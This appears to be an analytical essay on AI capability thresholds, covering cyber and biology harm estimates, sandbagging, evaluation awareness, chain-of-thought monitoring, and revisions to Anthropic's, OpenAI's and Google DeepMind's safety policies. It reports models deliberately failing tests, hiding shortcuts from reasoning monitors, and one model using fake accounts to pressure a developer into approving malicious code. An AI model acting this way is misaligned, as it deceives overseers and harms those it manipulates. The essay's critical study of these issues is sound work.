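For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that a model like Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000. If 60% of the added attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the extra harm is $12 billion a year. The 60% is Mythos Preview's later score on The Last Ones. Across ten kinds of attack, the extra harm totals $67.9 billion a year with public access and about $0.3 billion with access for vetted customers only. They compare these totals with the $1 billion in damage at which California's AI law counts an incident as catastrophic,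 although the law's figure is for one incident and theirs are for a year.

The paper states that most of its inputs are its authors' own rough estimates. The 60% chance that such an attack succeeds is especially shaky, because the paper's stage-by-stage estimate is 8.4%, which would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The paper also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

A bigger problem is that most of the total doesn't depend on the test. With the same assumptions, a model that never completes The Last Ones still adds $49.9 billion of harm, because nearly three-quarters of the Mythos Preview total comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes that the range doesn't measure. The formula may be a reason to worry about public access, but it doesn't show where to set a threshold on the range.

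Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that completes The Last Ones even once within 100 million tokens. They chose this threshold because no model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it in April. OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required none for Mythos Preview, which scored higher.

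The rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the type of interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The rule's strictness therefore depends on the number of runs. A model with a 2% success rate would trigger it 18% of the time in ten runs and 87% of the time in a hundred. The proposal does at least require testers to fix the number of runs in advance. It also includes higher thresholds for attacks on hardened targets, which the Zero Energy results have already made more useful than the lower ones.

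The shared threshold for automated AI research is based on the speed of progress instead of harm. A company crosses it if its models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview gained 16 points in 134 days on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year, so Anthropic didn't cross the threshold. But Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress over a year. If the 2.7 pace lasted that long and AI was responsible for it, Anthropic would cross its own threshold but not the shared one.

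The harm formula fails for biology because there is no data for any of its three terms. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the casualties are hypothetical. Researchers can use breach reports to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but they have nothing comparable for biology.

No test fills the gap either. Models have reached the top scores on question sets about planning an attack. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of the work. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering all of it. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand as a signal. Its testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less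 helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

Anterola and colleagues sketch a future rule that would also use a factor of two, applied to the chance of completing every stage of an attack. They would count only improvements at the hands-on stages, arguing that better planning leaves the overall chance unchanged. That isn't quite right, because when the chances at each stage are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. If planning succeeds half the time and everything after it succeeds one time in a thousand, perfect planning doubles the overall chance from 0.05% to 0.1%, but the attack still almost always fails. Nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this rule would require. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was "hard to be confident" whether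 a model passes even its lower biological threshold.

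## Can measured capability be lowered on purpose?

Suppose a model solves 2 of 10 tasks in a test where solving 5 would have triggered safeguards. The model may be unable to do better, or the testers may have been in a hurry and given it poor software or too little time. Somebody at the company may also have chosen those conditions because a higher score would be expensive, or the model may have failed some of the tasks on purpose. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these happened.

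Developers admit to weak testing. Researchers have caught models failing on purpose, but mostly in contrived experiments. There appears to be no public case of a developer deliberately under-testing a model to keep it below a threshold.

### Weak elicitation

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) admitted that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant capabilities. Lasting confidence is hard to achieve because a model's abilities can keep growing after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power when answering. A developer could test a model thoroughly in March and find in September that better techniques greatly improve its performance. Even if the developer had reported the March score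 honestly, it would no longer show what the model could do.

Outsiders also depend on the developer to describe the test correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed the token budget for one test as 1 million. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to unlimited. The mistake had made the test look weaker than it was, and nobody could have spotted it from the score.

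In that document, Anthropic concluded overall that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such a comparison can still be valid when the testing is somewhat weak. If both models get the same inadequate software, both scores will be too low, but the better model will usually still come out ahead. The comparison can't establish how close either model is to the limit, just as comparing two Soviet explosions at the same site couldn't, and it fails if one of the models held back on the tests.

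### A developer that wants a low score

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. A developer that wanted a low score could run the same test as one with a deadline, so an outsider would need internal messages, rejected test plans or a witness to tell them apart.

The nearest public examples concern what developers report. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. Both statements could be true, since other OpenAI models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding a bad result. But a developer with a bad result to hide could use the same argument without tampering with any test.

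A dispute about Anthropic's models bears more directly on thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had unusually good access, including to a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data.

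The disagreement shows that an outside group was readier than the company to think a warning was due, but it isn't evidence that anyone rigged a test. A developer that settled every doubtful call in its own favor would produce disagreements like this one, but so would an honest developer with a different view of the evidence, and we can't tell which from one case. A long series in which the developer always took the more convenient side would be stronger evidence that it was favoring itself.

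Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for volunteering alarming information and is moderately encouraged, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### A model that fails on purpose

An AI model may recognize a test and perform worse on it, so its score can be too low even when everyone at the company wants an accurate one. A warhead can't respond to a test in this way. When Iraq declared only short flights for its J-1 missile, people had made that choice, and inspectors could look for evidence of it in their documents and purchases. Giving inspectors full access to an AI company doesn't solve the problem, because the company's own staff may also believe the low score is accurate.

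Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in December 2024 that several leading models had sandbagged (deliberately scored lower) in artificial tests that gave them a reason to. The tests showed that models can sandbag, but not that they do so when a developer measures them against a threshold. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and reported in their 2025 system card that it had found little evidence of it. Other researchers gave models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). The researchers concluded that the models weren't yet good enough at either to cause severe harm by scheming. Those models are now far behind the best ones.

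Developers have since made sandbagging a regular part of their risk assessments. Anthropic gave it a section in an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, alongside the model's capacity to keep secrets and to reason in ways that humans can't read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

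Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a longer argument, mainly about Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2. It first claims that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", roughly the abilities a model would need to do harm without anyone noticing. Tests alone can't fully support this claim, because a model with strong covert capabilities might use them to fail the tests deliberately. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

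A model also needs some inclination to sandbag. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment (goals or tendencies their developer didn't intend) that is pervasive and that nobody has found. It gives four supporting arguments, based on:

- experience with earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely"
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, which makes it "somewhat unlikely"
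- the training that the current models received, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- an assessment of the current models' alignment, which makes it "unlikely"

Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a badly misaligned model had a one-in-three chance of getting past each of four independent checks. It would get past all four only about 1% of the time. But if it could recognize tests, that might help it with several checks at once, and the overall chance could be much closer to one in three.

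*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review of this argument, written for METR. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review based only on a report can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't detect that a model held back in the underlying tests.

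### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters for a capability threshold only if the model then performs differently. It doesn't by itself lower a score, since a model could try harder, as students usually do when they know they are taking an exam.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. This figure excludes any unstated suspicion. OpenAI describes an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. The increase appeared in both capability and alignment tests. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting around some safeguards, and warns that it may not stay visible in what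 the model writes.

Even occasional sandbagging could change whether a model is found to exceed a threshold. Suppose again that a model has a true success rate of 60% and its developer has promised safeguards above 50%. If the model deliberately fails every run it recognizes as a test, its score falls below 50% once it recognizes more than one run in six. If it recognizes 40% of the runs, it scores about 36%. Running the test a thousand times would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

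To correct the score, the developer would need to know how often the model had recognized the test and failed on purpose. If it knows only that this happened in 0% to 40% of runs, a score of 36% could mean a true success rate from 36% to 60%. Seismologists could correct their formula with an explosion of known yield, but a developer has no such reference for a new model because it is still trying to find out the model's true ability.

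Evaluation awareness has already led to one disagreement between an AI developer and a government tester. During a test by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. But Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the newer models had been trained better or had detected that they were being evaluated. These tests measured behavior rather than capability, but a low capability score can be ambiguous in the same way.

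Models also misjudge whether they are being tested. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar cites a case in which Mythos 5 convinced itself that a real environment was a simulation. In other experiments, Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was artificial, apparently because it treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means. A model that mistook a hacking test for a game might well try harder at it. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower test results, so no fixed correction like the seismologists' would remove its effect.

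### When the reasoning stops being evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, which can help a tester find out why a score was low. If the model was still working on the problem when it ran out of tokens, the tester should raise the limit. If it was considering how a high score would affect it, a higher limit probably won't help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the chance to read models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI contributed to the paper.

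*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a developer can damage this evidence by accident. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but among the shortcuts the model did take, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

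The 61% drop may partly reflect less discussion of shortcuts that the model considered but didn't take. Even if it reflects only shortcuts taken, the penalty worked much less well than it seems to have. If the model originally took 100 shortcuts, mentioning 89 in its reasoning and hiding 11, then after a 61% drop it would mention about 35. Those would be only 63.6% of the new total, so it would hide about 20. It would take fewer shortcuts overall but hide nearly twice as many. If it instead took as many shortcuts as before, it would hide about 36.

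After this training, an evaluator who read the model's reasoning would find less evidence of misbehavior. The evaluator would also have less reason to trust that finding, because the model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by no longer mentioning what it is doing, even if it keeps doing it. The experiment was about shortcuts, not deliberate failure in capability tests, but such a penalty could plausibly hide that too. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

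Other developers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI built a system to detect when training had graded a model's reasoning, and found that this had happened in past runs. It concluded that the grading probably had little effect on how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that conclusion and notes that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to grading in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. That figure doesn't measure how much the models learned to hide. OpenAI and Google could both be right, since the effect probably depends on what the training penalizes and how often.

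Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that misleading reasoning can make intentional misbehavior look unintentional. In a capability test, an evaluator could then mistake a deliberate failure for a real inability. Later models might also learn to produce misleading reasoning if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start their training. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits the damage to those claims. But the claims therefore depend more on other evidence, including tests that a model might recognize.

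Developers may lose the evidence that written reasoning provides even if they never penalize it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra could do more without writing any reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater capability, not to pressure on its reasoning during training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". If OpenAI is right about the cause, written reasoning will be least informative in the models most likely to cross a threshold.

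## How have AI developers changed their thresholds?

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. It is the latest listed on the company's policy page, which was updated on December 2, 2026. A government that wants to change a treaty has to persuade the other side, whereas changes to Anthropic's policy are proposed by its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, then approved by its board after consulting the company's oversight trust. Anthropic publishes the new text and a list of changes by the day the new version takes effect.

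Some changes to a threshold's wording are harmless. One way to judge a change is to compare which models in a hypothetical range would trigger duties under the old and new wording. The change relaxes the threshold if some models no longer trigger duties, tightens it if more models do or the duties grow, and clarifies it if the same models trigger the same duties as before.

### Two thresholds become one

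Anthropic worries about AI that automates AI research because new models could then arrive faster than anyone can test them. It added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower threshold if it could do all the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then had to meet its ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own.

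The upper level was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and refinements made after training another 3-fold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, and Anthropic rounded this to 1,000. The 3-fold figure was an informal estimate, and if the true figure were 2-fold, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold.

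Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was the old upper level in simpler words. Anthropic dropped the lower level and its promise to write an affirmative case, but still recommended that the industry produce a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining threshold.

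Anthropic dropped the lower level in February 2026. That same month, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company may have dropped the level because it had become too hard to test for or because a model would soon reach it, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

### What counts as double

Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the two-year test with two alternative tests. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it were to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" that it would expect without significant help from AI. The second test applied only if automation, rather than more staff or computing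 power, could plausibly account for much of the doubling.

In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one year. Because the gains multiply, that takes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

The figure of 81 is far below the old one of about 1,000, largely because the example leaves out refinements made after training. Without them, the older estimates give 11.8-fold a year and 138-fold for two years. The change of baseline was more important. The old test used progress from 2018 to 2024, which people can at least argue about from records. The new test depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed this year without AI. Nobody can observe that, so the baseline is uncertain, as it was in SALT II's rule on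 new missile types.

Version 3.4, in July 2026, added a second baseline. Progress must now also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose the company has always progressed 9-fold a year and still does, but would have slowed to 3-fold without AI. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 is 9, and this meets the April version's test of pace. Under the July version, the company would need an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

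Anthropic explained that in such a case the trend might just be continuing, whereas the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. It made another change in the same direction. In April, the threshold required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but by July this had to seem "likely". Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

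Anthropic's reasoning about speed is sound, since a steady pace leaves testers as much time between models as before. But in the example, AI is responsible for half of the company's progress. The measures Anthropic attaches to this threshold include complete logs of AI development and checks on what its AI systems are doing inside the company. Both would be worth having at that point even if progress were not speeding up.

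Under the second baseline, it also matters why Anthropic sped up in 2025. If AI had little to do with it, the faster pace can count toward the baseline once it has lasted for three generations, and a crossing requires double that pace. If AI was the cause, the baseline remains the slower pace from before. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining it.

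### The November 2026 determination

In the same August report, Anthropic estimated that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, according to Zinner. With a 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain, and the threshold would be 81-fold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the report covered. In its September 1 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's effect on the pace of its research was "in line with current trends".

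The next news came in documents for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Zinner compared the paragraph on this threshold across three versions of the filing:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
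- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, seems to contradict the last filing. Anthropic wrote in the card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. METR had made its observations by September 23, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it.

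As Zinner points out, both documents can be right, because the system card assesses one model and the filing concerns the company's pace. Version 3.0 had defined the threshold by what "a model could" do. Since version 3.1, Anthropic can cross it because of how fast its models are improving, even if no single model qualifies.

Other parts of the policy didn't change with the threshold. Anthropic's promises to delay development apply when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model it concludes has crossed this threshold. The filing announced that the threshold had been crossed but didn't name a model. The policy's wording leaves open whether Anthropic now has a highly capable model, will soon have one, or has met the threshold without having one, and Anthropic itself interprets that wording.

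A company that can treat a threshold as crossed based on a forecast can act sooner than one that waits for benchmark scores, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Version 2.2 already counted acceleration that Anthropic "observed or projected". But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing it, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the topics that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. The filing also doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

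### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic introduced version 2.2 as a public promise that it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under this version, if the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If those failed, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest of these steps.

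Version 3.0 contained no such general promise, but Anthropic promised to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

Williams and Freund trace the history of the clauses about competitors, which were in Anthropic's policy from the start. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version made the exception much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, in a way that put the world at serious risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many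 readers seem to have thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

Version 3.0 reversed the default. Under the old footnote, Anthropic kept its strict safeguards unless it found that a rival was behaving dangerously. Now it must delay only if it has good evidence that no competitor is close behind or that all of them have contained the risk better than it has. The difference is greatest when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it is now free to continue in cases where the old footnote would have kept the safeguards in place. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

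Under a third clause, by contrast, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### Hacking and biological weapons

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking but listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment". Anthropic promised to test for it, consult experts, publish notable results and consider restricting access to very capable models. It dropped the subject from version 3.0 without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

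Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic has continued to test for hacking ability and guard against it, though its policy does not require this. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It gave only vetted users direct access and set stricter filters on the public version.

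In May 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons easier to cross in one way and harder in another. The February version covered AI that could "significantly help" a team of experts make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May version includes weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it requires that the model be able to "functionally substitute" for rare world-class specialists. A model that made such specialists twice as productive without replacing them might have crossed the February threshold, but it wouldn't cross the May one. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace these specialists.

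### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards taken into account, a model had to rate medium or lower for OpenAI to release it, and high or lower for OpenAI to develop it further. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels, and it allowed OpenAI to release a High model with sufficient safeguards. This relaxed the release rule only a little, because good safeguards could already bring a high model down to medium under the 2023 version.

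OpenAI relaxed its framework by removing persuasion, which it planned to handle through usage rules and other policies instead. Five months later, although it had presumably seen much the same research, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI also defined its Critical level for self-improvement partly by speed. A model reaches that level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This is a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's doubling. But OpenAI measures it against a fixed year, so it can't make the threshold harder to reach by revising its estimate of what would have happened without AI.

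OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added competitor clauses in 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The company wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

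### Which way the changes went

The table sorts Anthropic's main changes by their effect on its duties.

| Change | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to survive and copy itself triggers more testing, no longer stricter safeguards | 2.0 (October 2024) | Relaxation |
| ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | 2.2 (May 2025) | Relaxation |
| Entry-level researcher threshold removed | 3.0 (February 2026) | Relaxation |
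| General promise to pause removed | 3.0 | Relaxation |
| Cyber operations removed | 3.0 | Relaxation |
| Threshold for sabotage by AI systems added | 3.0 | Tightening |
| Regular risk reports required | 3.0 | Tightening |
| Two-year test becomes a doubling test | 3.1 (April 2026) | Depends on the baseline |
| Oversight trust can demand outside review | 3.2 (April 2026) | Tightening |
| Novel weapons threshold rewritten | 3.3 (May 2026) | Mixed |
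| Second baseline added to the doubling test | 3.4 (July 2026) | Relaxation |
| Company must disclose that it has made redactions | 3.4 | Tightening |

Few of the important changes are pure clarifications. Anthropic described version 3.1 as mostly clarification, but acknowledged some substantive changes to the research threshold. Version 3.4's explanation of the second baseline comes closest to a pure clarification, since Anthropic presents it as what the company had meant all along. It is still a relaxation, because some cases that would have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording no longer do.

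Most of the changes that tightened Anthropic's rules concern what the company must report and who may review it, while most of those that loosened the rules concern what counts as crossing a threshold and what the company must then do.

The insider exclusion took effect the same month Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level involves many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but a company about to miss its own standard would also have had a motive to make it.

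### The case for rewriting

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would be a clear event that gave governments and rivals a reason to act together. But its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, and because the company was itself unsure, it had only a weak case to make to others. Governments also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

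Some of the later safeguards also looked out of reach for a company acting alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had not yet defined its higher safeguards, so it could have technically kept its promises by making them easy to meet. It wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and openly changed the promises instead.

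One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was the incentive not to declare a crossing. If the rewrite worked as intended, Anthropic should have become readier to declare crossings after February 2026. In November it did declare one, on the basis of a forecast, when it could have pointed to the system card and waited. It had made that threshold harder to reach only four months earlier, and declaring a crossing so soon would have made little sense if the change was meant to avoid one. This is some evidence for the defense, but it is only one case, and Anthropic had another incentive to declare the crossing, because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus.

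Anthropic's broadest argument is that stopping alone might not make the world safer. If the most careful developer pauses and the others don't, then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is possible, but it depends on facts nobody has established, such as how quickly rivals would fill the gap and how much they learn from the leader. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". Any developer that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

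### The case against

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The escape clause only partly answers this criticism. It allowed an exception to the old promise if a rival behaved dangerously, but Anthropic didn't invoke it. Instead, the company removed the promise on the grounds that such a situation was likely to arise. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had also let people go on believing the commitment was binding.

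Williams and Freund also argue that by removing its promise to pause, Anthropic gave up one of the few means it had of solving the collective problem it cites as its reason for the change. A company that stops work at great expense gives everyone else a strong reason to believe that the danger is serious, and it might push governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then explaining why work is continuing won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund add that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be campaigning much harder for regulation.

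Even so, they came to see the rewrite more favorably after first reacting negatively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would abandon under pressure. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

Anthropic's treatment of the research threshold in November drew harsher criticism. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses that part of the system card under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The public record doesn't support an accusation that strong, since the card and the filing are consistent with each other. But a reader needs the filing, the card and three versions of the policy to establish this, and still wouldn't know whether the forecast is reliable.

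## Would training compute or perplexity be harder to game?

Nobody can count "significant help" or "double the rate of progress", so the developer that wrote those words also gets to interpret them. Arms control negotiators often avoided this problem by limiting something they could count. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers, because satellites could photograph a silo but not the warheads on the missile inside. SALT II dealt with warheads through a counting rule, which assigns an agreed value to an object without anyone measuring it. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several.

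Such limits encourage people to improve whatever isn't counted. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while both stayed within the launcher limits.

Governments already count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

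### Counting operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Here "parameters" is the number of weights in the model, and "tokens" is the length of its training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. The hardware gives a second estimate. If 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in just under four months.

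President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that the order cited biological, chemical and cyber dangers to justify a threshold based on an input to training. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that September California adopted the same number in its frontier AI law, SB 53. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

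The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, also added up over all of training. Under its preamble, the total includes computation for any work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data. A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California, the number is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a "frontier model", however dangerous it is.

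Training compute has advantages over a capability test. A developer has to plan its computing budget before training starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists. Measuring compute doesn't depend on testers getting the model's best work, and the model can't lower the count by failing on purpose. A developer could still report a false number, as Japan did with its cruisers, but that number would have to match the developer's chip purchases, electricity use and internal records.

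### How a fixed line erodes

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the method combines the trend in capabilities with data on how much compute each model used, then estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

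If that rate continues, a line at 10^26 operations erodes as follows.

| Years after setting the line | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10^26 | Operations that a 10^26 model would first have taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

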